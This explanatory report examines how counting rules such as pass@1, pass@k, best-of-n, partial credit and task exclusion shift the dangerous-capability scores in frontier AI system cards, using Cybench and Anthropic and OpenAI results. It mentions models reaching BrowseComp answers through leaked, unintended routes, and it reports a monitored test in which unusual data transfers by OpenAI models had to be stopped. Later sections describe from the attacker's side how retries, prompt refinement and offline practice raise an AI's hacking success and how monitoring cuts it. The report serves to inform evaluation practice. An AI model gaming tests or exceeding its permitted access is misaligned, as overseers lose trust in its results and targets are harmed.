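# How scoring rules and task selection change the dangerous-capability scores of frontier AI models

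## What a capability score is made of

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping to make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Leading AI developers run these tests on new models and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model. Much of the evidence about danger in these cards consists of a few percentages, although the cards are long and cover other subjects. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 runs past 150 pages. In the card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lists assessments of honesty, user wellbeing and safeguards alongside the dangerous-capability tests that its own policy requires.

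Those percentages matter because developers have made commitments that depend on them. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that crosses a capability threshold calls for tighter security and stricter controls on its release, according to the survey of such rules in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A threshold is a score, or a level of capability described in words, at which a developer has said it will draw a stronger conclusion about a model or add protections. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had capabilities relating to the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons but not of novel ones, and this judgement determined which protections the company applied. It also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for automated AI research.

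A low score can also be used as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is called a rule-out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a sample paragraph in which an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory-troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. Human novices score 60% on the imaginary test, and its multiple-choice questions are probably easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% presumably cannot help with that work either. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more testing.

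Developers sometimes rule out a dangerous capability by comparing one model with another. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That inference requires both models' scores to be calculated the same way.

### A hacking task, and forty of them

Many hacking scores come from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which began as competition exercises for human security teams. The organisers build a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a secret string, called the flag, in it. A player who finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag, and a program checks whether the submitted string matches.

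A task called MOTP, short for "multiple one-time password", shows the pattern. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the player can read a website's source code, which contains a username and password. The login page also requires one-time codes, but a type-checking bug makes it accept a true-or-false value in place of the correct number. A player who notices both the leaked credentials and the bug can log in and collect the flag.

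MOTP belongs to Cybench, a public benchmark that appears in system cards, including the one for Claude Opus 4.5. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. Sixteen tasks cover cryptography, eight cover web security, and the rest cover reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous topics. With 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 percentage points.

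Zhang and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Eleven tasks took 11 minutes or less and eleven took more than two hours, so removing a few tasks from either end would noticeably change the difficulty of the test.

First solve times are less precise than they look. For the HackTheBox tasks, the researchers used the fastest of the eight teams that finished the whole competition, which leaves out any faster team that finished only part of it. They started the clock when the event opened, regardless of which task the team worked on first. For MOTP, the first solves were announced 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest. The researchers settled on 52 minutes because the organisers had released a second batch of tasks at the four-hour mark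 and had labelled MOTP easy. First solve times are good enough to sort tasks into easy and hard, but they are weak evidence that a model matches a human team minute for minute.

### Five decisions between the runs and the percentage

Suppose a tester gives a model *N* tasks and *n* attempts at each. An attempt, which many system cards call a trial, is one independent run at one task. On a given task, the model succeeds in *c* of its *n* attempts. The fraction *c*/*n* estimates *p*, the model's chance of succeeding at that task in a single attempt, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is poor when *n* is small. For example, if *p* = 0.5, the model has a 1 in 16 chance of failing all of its first four attempts, and an estimate based on those attempts would be 0.

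The raw results therefore form a grid with *N* rows and *n* columns. Turning this grid into a headline percentage requires five decisions.

1. How attempts combine. The tester can average them, which gives pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Or the tester can credit a task when at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which gives pass@k.
2. What counts as success. A CTF task can score 1 for the flag and 0 for anything less. It can also carry partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for a task that the model completes only in part.
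3. What help the model gets. In an unguided run it receives the goal and the starting files. In a guided run it also receives intermediate questions, hints or part of the solution.
4. Which tasks count. This fixes the denominator, the number of tasks or runs over which the tester averages. Some tasks are broken, because the environment fails or the grader rejects correct answers; some are infeasible as set; others are sound, but the tester never ran them. A developer may also choose a subset on purpose, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5 with what it calls the "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks.
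5. Which runs count. Some runs crash. In others the model refuses the task, or gets the answer by a route that the test's designers never intended.

In symbols, with *c*ᵢ for the successes on task *i*, the estimate of pass@1 is

$$\text{pass@1} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

and every one of the five decisions changes something in it: the way the *c*ᵢ enter, what adds to *c*ᵢ, the *p* that lies behind it, *N*, or *n*.

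Testing software leaves these choices to the tester. Inspect is a toolkit from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for running tests of this kind. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a page in the Inspect manual, lists several ways to reduce repeated attempts at a task to one score. The mean is the default, but a tester can instead choose the maximum, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, the probability that all *k* succeed, or a rule that gives credit only for at least *k* successes. One function lets the tester decide whether a missing value stops the calculation, is left out of the average or counts as zero. Inspect displays the first metric of the first score as the headline number unless the tester changes that setting, so the order of a list in a configuration file can determine which percentage people see.

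Cybench scores agents in three ways, which can give three different results on the same task. On the MOTP task, Zhang and colleagues' agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0 in its unguided run. In its guided run, it recovered the flag, which earns 1, and answered four of the five intermediate questions correctly, which earns 4/5 under partial credit.

A single document can use different rules for which runs count. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 card after an improved check found unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a web-research test of general ability. For the model working as a single agent, the company marked three such solutions wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents, it found eleven, blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. Eight came out correct again, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If the company had marked all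 eleven wrong, the drop would have been between three and four times as large. These changes are small because BrowseComp has many problems. On a 40-task benchmark, eleven disputed tasks would be more than a quarter of the total.

Better prompts, better tools and longer time limits also raise scores, often by a lot, but they change what the model does. Here, the model and its tools stay fixed and only the counting rules vary. Hints also change the model's behaviour, but this report groups guidance with the counting rules because testers publish guided and unguided results as scores on the same benchmark.

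*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), makes a similar distinction. It says that scoring criteria and graders should always match across the results being compared, but prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find the best each can do. The guide does not cover tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as CTF tasks, though the Network says its practices apply to many of those too. Agreement on such matters is recent. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST introduced its own draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

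### One grid, ten scores

The following results are invented. A model makes four unguided attempts at each of five CTF tasks, so *N* = 5 and *n* = 4. Each task has four steps, ending with recovering the flag. Each cell gives the number of steps the model completed, so a 4 means it got the flag.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
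| B | 4 | 2 | crash | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 (shortcut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three entries in the table require a scoring decision. The test machine crashed during the third attempt at task B. On task C, the model's only success came from finding the flag in a file the testers had left behind. The server for task E never started, so no model could have solved it. Unless otherwise stated in the rule below, the crash counts as a failure, the shortcut counts as a success, and task E stays in the task set.

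| Counting rule | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All four attempts must succeed | 1 of 5 tasks | 20% |
| pass@1, shortcut marked wrong | 6 of 20 attempts | 30% |
| pass@1 | 7 of 20 attempts | 35% |
| pass@1, crashed run removed | (1 + 2/3 + 1/4) ÷ 5 | 38% |
| First attempt only | 2 of 5 tasks | 40% |
| pass@1, task E removed | 7 of 16 attempts | 44% |
| Partial credit, average of all attempts | 44 of 80 steps | 55% |
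| pass@4 | 3 of 5 tasks | 60% |
| pass@4, task E removed | 3 of 4 tasks | 75% |
| Partial credit, best attempt, task E removed | 15 of 16 steps | 94% |

Each of these scores can be justified. Somebody who wants to know how dependable the model is might reasonably ask for four successes out of four. There is a strong case for removing Task E, since keeping it caps every model's score at 80%. The 94% looks the least natural, but Zhang and colleagues report a partial-credit score from the best of three attempts in part of their paper, and a tester who drops a broken task from such a score gets the same kind of figure.

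Unlike the other gaps, the one between 35% and 40% is due to luck. Both scores estimate pass@1, the first from the average of all four attempts and the second from the first attempt alone, which happened to go well on task B. More attempts would bring these two estimates together. Pass@1 and pass@4 measure different things, so they would still differ however many attempts were made, unless the model either always or never solves each task.

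The second table does not include guidance because a guided score requires new runs. If the testers gave the model one guided run at each task and it recovered the flag on A, B and D, its guided score would be 60%. This matches the pass@4 score above, but the model would have solved a different set of tasks.

Suppose the developer had announced before testing that a score under 50% would rule the capability out. The model's pass@1 score of 35% would rule it out, but its pass@4 score of 60% would leave the question open. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they fixed such score ranges before or after running the test. This is a sensible request, but setting a threshold in advance constrains very little if the developer can still choose the scoring rule. With these twenty attempts, a developer who chose the rule afterwards could report a score on either side of 50% and give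 a respectable reason for the choice.

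## One attempt or many: pass@1 and pass@k

The invented model in the last table scored 35% when the tester averaged its attempts and 60% when one success in four attempts was enough to pass a task. The gap can be larger in published scores because developers often run a dozen or more attempts at each task, and some report only the best one.

### Pass@k, all-k and best-of-n

On a single task, pass@1 is *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A stricter rule, written Pass^k in *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), credits the task only when all *k* attempts succeed, which has probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, pass@1 is 90%, pass@10 is almost exactly 100%, and Pass^10 is 35%. A benchmark's score averages these values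 over its tasks.

Some tests give each attempt a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. When the task is to speed up a program, each attempt yields a speedup such as 50× or 120×, and the tester can report the mean, the median or the best of *n* attempts. When scores are compared with a threshold, best-of-n behaves like pass@k, because the best of 30 runs clears the threshold exactly when at least one run does. A model that clears the threshold in 5% of its runs has a 79% chance of clearing it at least once in 30.

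"Pass@1 averaged over 30 trials" and "pass@30" are easy to confuse because both involve 30 attempts per task. If a model solves a task in 3 of the 30, its pass@1 on that task is 10% and its pass@30 is 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports pass@30 for the company's hacking suite but an average pass@1 of 0.93 for Cybench, one part of that suite.

The number of attempts per problem, *n*, affects the precision of a pass@1 score but not its meaning. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on benchmarks for code-writing models, notes that most such models have a reported pass@1 score but that *n* varies widely. The StarCoder team, for example, ran 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's API.

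### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@10 is to make ten attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds. This is right on average but jumpy, because each task scores either 0 or 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed making more than *k* attempts and using all of them. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests that check each solution. For a task with *c* successes in *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, their estimate is

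$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick *k* failed attempts, divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* of the *n* attempts.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts and the tester wants pass@10. Ten attempts picked at random miss all three successes only if those successes are among the other twenty, which has a probability of 20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28, or 28%. The estimate of pass@10 is therefore 72%.

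A tester might substitute 3/30 for *p* and calculate 1 − 0.9¹⁰, which gives 65%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives an estimate that is too low on average, and that the gap does not fully close even when *n* is more than five times *k*. This happens because *c*/*n* is a noisy estimate of *p*, and the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ flattens as *p* rises. Underestimating *p* therefore lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

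For example, a model that makes two attempts at a task with *p* = 0.5 has a true pass@2 of 75%. It fails both attempts a quarter of the time, succeeds once half the time and succeeds twice a quarter of the time. The shortcut scores these outcomes as 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5%, so its estimate is biased low. The formula above scores them as 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%. The formula works because it averages over every set of *k* attempts that can be drawn from the *n*, and each set is a fair sample of *k* attempts. With the shortcut, a developer who ran more attempts would tend to report a higher pass@k for the same model.

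On the invented grid, the formula gives 47% for pass@2 and 55% for pass@3, so raising k from 2 to 3 would be enough to move the model above the 50% threshold.

The matching estimate for the all-k rule is the number of ways to pick *k* successes divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts. A model that succeeds in 27 of 30 attempts has a pass@1 of 90%, but the estimated chance that ten attempts all succeed is 28%.

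### How far apart the two scores can be

Readers often have only one of the two numbers and want to know the other. If a benchmark's pass@1 is *P*, then

$$P \;\le\; \text{pass@}k \;\le\; 1-(1-P)^k$$

The lower limit holds because *k* attempts at a task are at least as likely to produce a success as one attempt is. Pass@k equals *P* when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The upper limit follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the curve flattens, spreading the values of *p* apart while keeping their average fixed can only lower the average result. Pass@k is therefore highest when every task has the same *p*.

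A pass@1 of 20% is compatible with any pass@12 from 20% to 93%. The lower limit is always the pass@1 score, and the table gives the upper limit for some other cases.

| pass@1 | Highest possible pass@4 | Highest possible pass@12 | Highest possible pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 46% | 79% |
| 20% | 59% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 87% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Conversely, a pass@12 of 80% is consistent with a pass@1 anywhere from about 12.5% to 80%. A model at the top of that range solves four-fifths of the tasks every time, while a model at the bottom fails about seven attempts in eight.

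Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10 scores. Suppose both score 40% on pass@1 over ten tasks. If the first model always solves the same four tasks and never solves the other six, its pass@10 is also 40%. If the second has a 40% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@10 is 99.4%. Under the all-k rule, which counts a task as solved only if all ten attempts succeed, the first model still scores 40%, while the second scores about 0.01%. Even if the second model's success rate fell to 10% on every task, its pass@10 would be 65%, still higher than the first model's.

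### How pass@k grows with k

Real models fall between the limits. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Chen and colleagues also tested two weaker models. Going from one attempt to 100 raised GPT-J's score from 11.6% to 27.7% and GPT-Neo's from 6.4% to 21.3%.

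The reason for the slow growth is that tasks differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues print three sample problems for which Codex's chance of success per attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. From these chances one can work out how a three-task benchmark would behave:

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
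| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Most of the gain from the first ten attempts comes from the middle problem. After that, almost all further growth comes from the hardest one. A problem the model can never solve adds nothing at any *k*, so pass@k levels off at the share of tasks the model can ever solve.

The best temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also depends on *k*. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A pass@1 and a pass@k reported side by side may therefore come from different runs, in which case the limits in the previous table do not apply to them.

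### One attempt and three on Cybench

The 2024 Cybench paper gives an early example of the attempt rule changing a ranking. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one unguided attempt at each of the 40 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 17.5% (seven tasks) and GPT-4o second with 12.5% (five). They then gave these two models three attempts per task and kept the best result. With the same agent software, both scored 17.5%.

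The models differ by two tasks in the first comparison, so luck could explain the lead, its disappearance, or both. The tie also depended on the software around the model. When the agent could type into a live terminal session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20% on the best of three attempts and GPT-4o scored 10%. With a simpler agent, prompted to issue commands without writing out a plan, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15% on the best of three attempts, less than it had scored in one attempt with the fuller agent.

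### Best and mean in Anthropic's AI research tests

Anthropic's tests of automated AI research mostly produce continuous scores. The company writes in the Opus 4.6 card that it runs 30 trials of every test and reports the highest score for most tests.

In one task, the model must write prompts and code that help Claude Haiku 3, an older, weaker model, do better on a text-based reinforcement-learning problem. The threshold is a score of 0.9, which Anthropic equates with about eight hours of human work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a best score of 0.975 but a mean below 0.9. Opus 4.6 had the same best score, but its mean was well above the threshold. Comparing only the best scores would miss this improvement in the typical run.

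Another task asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does a computer chip's heaviest calculations. The formal threshold is a 100× speedup. Anthropic estimates that 200× represents about 8 hours of human expert work and 300× about 40 hours. Opus 4.6's best result was 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and 427× with an experimental one. Both figures are maxima, so the gap reflects the scaffold, and perhaps some luck, rather than a comparison of a best run with an average. The mean exceeded 100×. On Anthropic's scale, the model's best result represents slightly less than 8 hours of expert work with the standard scaffold and well over 40 hours with the experimental one.

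Opus 4.5's best score on the kernel task was 252×, higher than the 190× Opus 4.6 reached with the standard scaffold. Yet Anthropic describes the newer model's performance on the task as substantially higher than that of its predecessors, based on the full distribution of runs. Assuming the setups were comparable, the maximum fell while the typical run improved. A maximum is a poor guide to progress between models because it depends on a single run.

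A single successful run can also be enough to cross a threshold. On the middle version of a forecasting task, which Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work, Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline in one trial. If there were 30 trials, it succeeded about 3% of the time, but the best-of-30 rule counts the threshold as crossed.

Anthropic uses the mean for its hard subset of SWE-bench Verified. The threshold there is to solve more than half of 45 problems on average over ten trials, and Opus 4.6 fell just short with an average of 21.24. Had Anthropic counted every problem that the model solved at least once, 23 different problems would have been enough to cross. An average of 21.24 already implies at least 22, so the model would have stayed under the threshold only if it solved almost exactly the same problems every time. (Ten whole-number results cannot average 21.24, so the number of valid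 runs per problem was presumably not always ten.)

Anthropic has a practical argument for reporting maxima. An automated review of the Opus 4.6 tests found grading failures and other infrastructure faults, but Anthropic judged that these did not affect the overall picture, partly because it had run 30 trials and taken the best. That is reasonable for faults that turn a success into a failure, since one clean run is enough. But the maximum is the worst choice for faults that turn a failure into a success, because a single false success decides the score.

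A reported score can also be the maximum across several versions of a model. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, and many of its dangerous-capability scores come from whichever snapshot did best. If five snapshots have equal ability and random error shifts each one's average score by about two percentage points, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points above their true average. Anthropic calls the practice conservative, and it is for a developer looking for signs of danger, but the score may come from a snapshot other than the one the company released.

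### OpenAI's attempt rules

The hacking chapter of OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 contains several attempt rules. For professional-level CTF tasks, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per task and recorded "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is an attempt). It used pass@1 for CVE-Bench, a public benchmark in which the model attacks real flaws in web applications. In its cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into from start to finish, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. An outside company, Irregular, reported average success rates on its own challenges.

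To see how much the rules differ, take a task that a model solves once in 16 attempts:

| Test in the GPT-5.2 card | Rule | Credit for 1 success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF | pass@12 from 16 attempts | 75% or 100% |
| CVE-Bench | pass@1 | 6% |
| Cyber range | at least one success in 16 | 100% |
| Irregular's challenges | average success rate | 6% |

The CTF row has two entries because OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. If the company applied Chen and colleagues' formula to the 16 attempts, a task solved once scores 75% and a task solved twice scores 95%. If "best set" means the 12 most successful of the 16 attempts, a task solved once scores 100% and the metric is equivalent to pass@16. The phrase could also mean that OpenAI ran several batches of 16, perhaps with different settings, and published the best batch.

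OpenAI says it uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench to test whether the model consistently finds vulnerabilities that its security experts consider fairly straightforward. Consistency keeps an attacker's costs down and may help the attacker avoid defences that look for large numbers of attempts. OpenAI treats excellent results on the CTF tasks, CVE-Bench and the cyber range as necessary but not sufficient for its High level of hacking capability, so a model has to do well under both a lenient scoring rule and a strict one to reach that level.

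The cyber range counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, which makes small differences between models look decisive. GPT-5.2 passed six of nine scenarios and the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed seven. They differed on one scenario, a simulated financial company, where one model may have succeeded once and the other not at all. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 16 on that scenario would still fail all 16 attempts about 36% of the time. A pass could also mean 16 successes, and the table of results would look the same.

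OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. If both figures follow the pass@12 rule in the GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5's pass@1 was between about 3% and 27%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was between about 11% and 76%. Although these ranges overlap, the newer model was very likely better per attempt too, but the two percentages alone do not show by how much.

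OpenAI relies more on single attempts in its tests of AI research ability. One test, scored by pass@1, has 20 problems that each held up an OpenAI project for at least a day. The best model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached 8%. With 12 attempts per problem, its score could have been anywhere from 8% to 63%. OpenAI concluded from its research tests as a group that GPT-5.2 was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

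None of these rules sets how long an attempt can be. Zhang and colleagues stopped their Cybench agent after 15 rounds of command and response in unguided runs. Irregular allowed GPT-5.2 up to 1,000 turns per challenge, enough for a model to try an approach, see it fail and start again many times. Twelve attempts of 15 rounds add up to 180 rounds, so a pass@1 score from a long run can involve more trial and error than a pass@12 score from short ones.

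### Instability, and the case for pass@k

Hariri and colleagues argue that testers should stop using pass@k to rank models. They ran each of eleven models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems, ranked the models by average accuracy over all 80 runs, and measured how many runs each scoring rule needed before its ranking settled into that order. On one set, average accuracy needed about 44 runs and pass@k about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On the remaining two sets, pass@k often failed to reach that order.

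Part of this result comes from using average accuracy as the reference. Pass@k measures something different, so it can rank models differently however many runs there are, as the two models with a 40% average show. A mismatch between the two rankings is therefore not always due to noise. The researchers' simulation is cleaner evidence. They created eleven artificial models with known chances of success on 30 questions, and every rule eventually ranked them correctly, but pass@k needed more runs.

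Under the CTF rule in the GPT-5.2 card, with 16 attempts and Chen and colleagues' formula, the first success on a task raises its pass@12 from 0% to 75% but raises its pass@1 by only 6 points. This makes pass@k noisy on hard tasks, where it depends heavily on whether one rare success occurred. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting an estimate of the average success rate with a margin of uncertainty, and declaring no winner when two models' margins overlap. Their preferred estimate always ranks models in the same order as the plain average if the tester starts with no prior information, so a developer could follow most of this advice without new mathematics.

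Their argument about ranking is good, but it has less force when a tester wants to know whether a model can solve a task at all. One real success in 30 attempts shows that it can, and an average of 3% tends to obscure this. Chen and colleagues defended repeated attempts by arguing that programmers also work by trying something, testing it and fixing what went wrong.

Pass@k reflects what a model can achieve in practice only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct programs. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to pick out a correct one, but only 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Most of the benefit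 of 100 attempts came from having a reliable check, which in a capture-the-flag (CTF) task is the flag.

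## Whether repeated attempts should count when the question is danger

A real attacker has no flag to check an answer against, and may not get a second try. Whether pass@k is the right score for a dangerous capability therefore depends on the attacker's circumstances as well as on the model. The argument for it has five premises:

1. One success is enough to cause the harm.
2. The attacker can recognise a success without an answer key.
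3. Failed attempts cost little and do not alert the target.
4. The attacker can afford *k* attempts.
5. Attempts differ enough from one another for retrying to help.

If all five hold, pass@k is the attacker's chance of causing harm.

### Objections and replies

The best argument against treating one success as enough comes from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required consistency, which lets an attacker do damage at scale or avoid discovery. A model that breaks into one network in 30 tries would fall well short of that consistency. But an attacker can reuse some successes. Once a model has written a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), the attacker can run it against other machines with the same flaw, however often the model failed before. One success is not enough if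 the model must do new work for each victim.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers can usually tell whether a hack has worked, because they get into the account or the scrambled text becomes readable. Success is harder to recognise in the earlier steps, where a model can report flaws that do not exist and somebody has to test them. Anthropic raises a related doubt in the Opus 4.5 card, saying that success only at a high "pass-at-N" (its name for pass@k) may not directly help novices who need full autonomy, although a model that explores and tests hypotheses by itself could still help experts. A novice may be unable to tell a promising run from a dead end. Where a computer can detect success, though, a short script can restart the model until it succeeds, so the novice does not have to judge the runs.

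Failed attempts often set an attacker back and get noticed. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from "stateful" targets, which retain the effects of earlier attempts. A login page, for example, may lock the account after several wrong passwords. For stateful targets, they set *k*, the number of attempts allowed, to 1.

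Many targets lie between these extremes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. If attempts are independent, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

$$\frac{p\,(1-r^k)}{1-r}, \qquad r=(1-p)(1-d)$$

where *r* is the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing. When *d* = 0 this equals pass@k, and when *d* = 1 it equals pass@1. For a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts, with up to 30 attempts available:

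| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

Even a modest chance of detection removes most of the benefit of retrying. Attackers can get around this by studying the target, building a copy and practising on that, as Wei and colleagues point out. They can also attack many targets once each. A model with a 5% success rate, used once against each of 1,000 similar companies, would break into about 50, so the number of victims in that case depends on pass@1.

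One objection to counting repeated attempts is that pass@k has no natural stopping point. Any model with a success rate above zero will succeed eventually, so a score at *k* = 10,000 may describe an attack that nobody would pay for. One answer is to fix the budget instead of the number of attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a Cybench task as solved only if the model's token costs stayed under a cap, and plots success against that cap. Success rises steadily with spending. An attacker who keeps trying until the first success will spend, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At $20 an attempt and a 1% success rate, that comes to $2,000, which a single ransom payment could easily cover.

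Finally, retrying may not help a model that fails because it lacks an idea. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about OpenAI's September 2026 model, gives figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four, so three more tries solved only about 29% of the tasks it had first failed. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, solving about 93% of the tasks it had first failed. These figures are second-hand, but they show how much the benefit of retrying can vary between models. This is a weak objection to pass@k as a score, because if a model's attempts are all alike, its measured pass@k will stay close to its pass@1.

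### Hacking on a fixed budget

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could gain from a small, fixed amount of computing power. They tested an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a benchmark built from a competition for high-school students. With up to 20 rounds of command and response per attempt, the model's pass@1 was 0.58. The researchers then allowed the attacker eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36 for the whole set of tasks, but no help from people or stronger models.

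The budget allowed up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each, five attempts of 50 rounds each, or up to 15 rounds of prompt refinement, in which the model read its last failed attempt and wrote itself new advice before trying again. The best use of the budget raised the number of tasks solved by more than 40%, from about 21 to at least 29.

Refining the prompt between attempts worked better than simply repeating it, so pass@k can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. With refinement, each attempt builds on the last, so the attempts are not independent and the usual formula for estimating pass@k does not apply. The researchers had to count directly how many tasks the model had solved by a given round.

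They also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of practice tasks. A short period of training improved its results on the test tasks. Longer training raised its pass@1 on the practice tasks but lowered its pass@k for larger *k*, because its solutions had become less varied. An attacker who gets only one try would want the version with the highest pass@1, but one who can retry freely might do better with a version that has had less training.

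The experiment used easy tasks and a model far behind today's best, so the 40% figure will not carry over to current systems, but Wei and colleagues' advice applies more widely. They recommend that testers keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

### Four kinds of attack

Pass@k suits the search for a flaw in software that the attacker holds offline. The attacker can restore the program after every crash, try again without being noticed, and run an exploit to see whether it works. Anthropic similarly argues in the Opus 4.6 card that even a model with a moderate success rate could be a real help in attacking web applications, because attackers can often test web exploits locally and failure has less serious consequences for them.

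An attacker breaking into a live, monitored network may not get repeated attempts, because failed ones can alert the defenders. One of OpenAI's cyber-range scenarios temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defences at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 failed this scenario, although one success in 16 trials would have been a pass. OpenAI acknowledges that its range does not yet represent a hardened target with defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack, so a pass in the other scenarios probably overstates what the model could do against an alert defender. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evading defences, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

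Real-world monitoring can interrupt an attack. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, security monitoring at UK AISI detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. However, an attack may do its damage before anyone notices.

Many intrusions include both a stage the attacker can retry and a stage that allows only one attempt. Suppose a model must first write an exploit offline, which works in 10% of attempts, and then use it on a live network, where the model gets one chance and succeeds 20% of the time. With 30 offline attempts, the attacker has a 96% chance of getting a working exploit and a 19% chance of completing the attack. A test that ran the two stages together would give a pass@1 of 2%, which understates that 19% risk, and a pass@30 of 45%, which overstates it.

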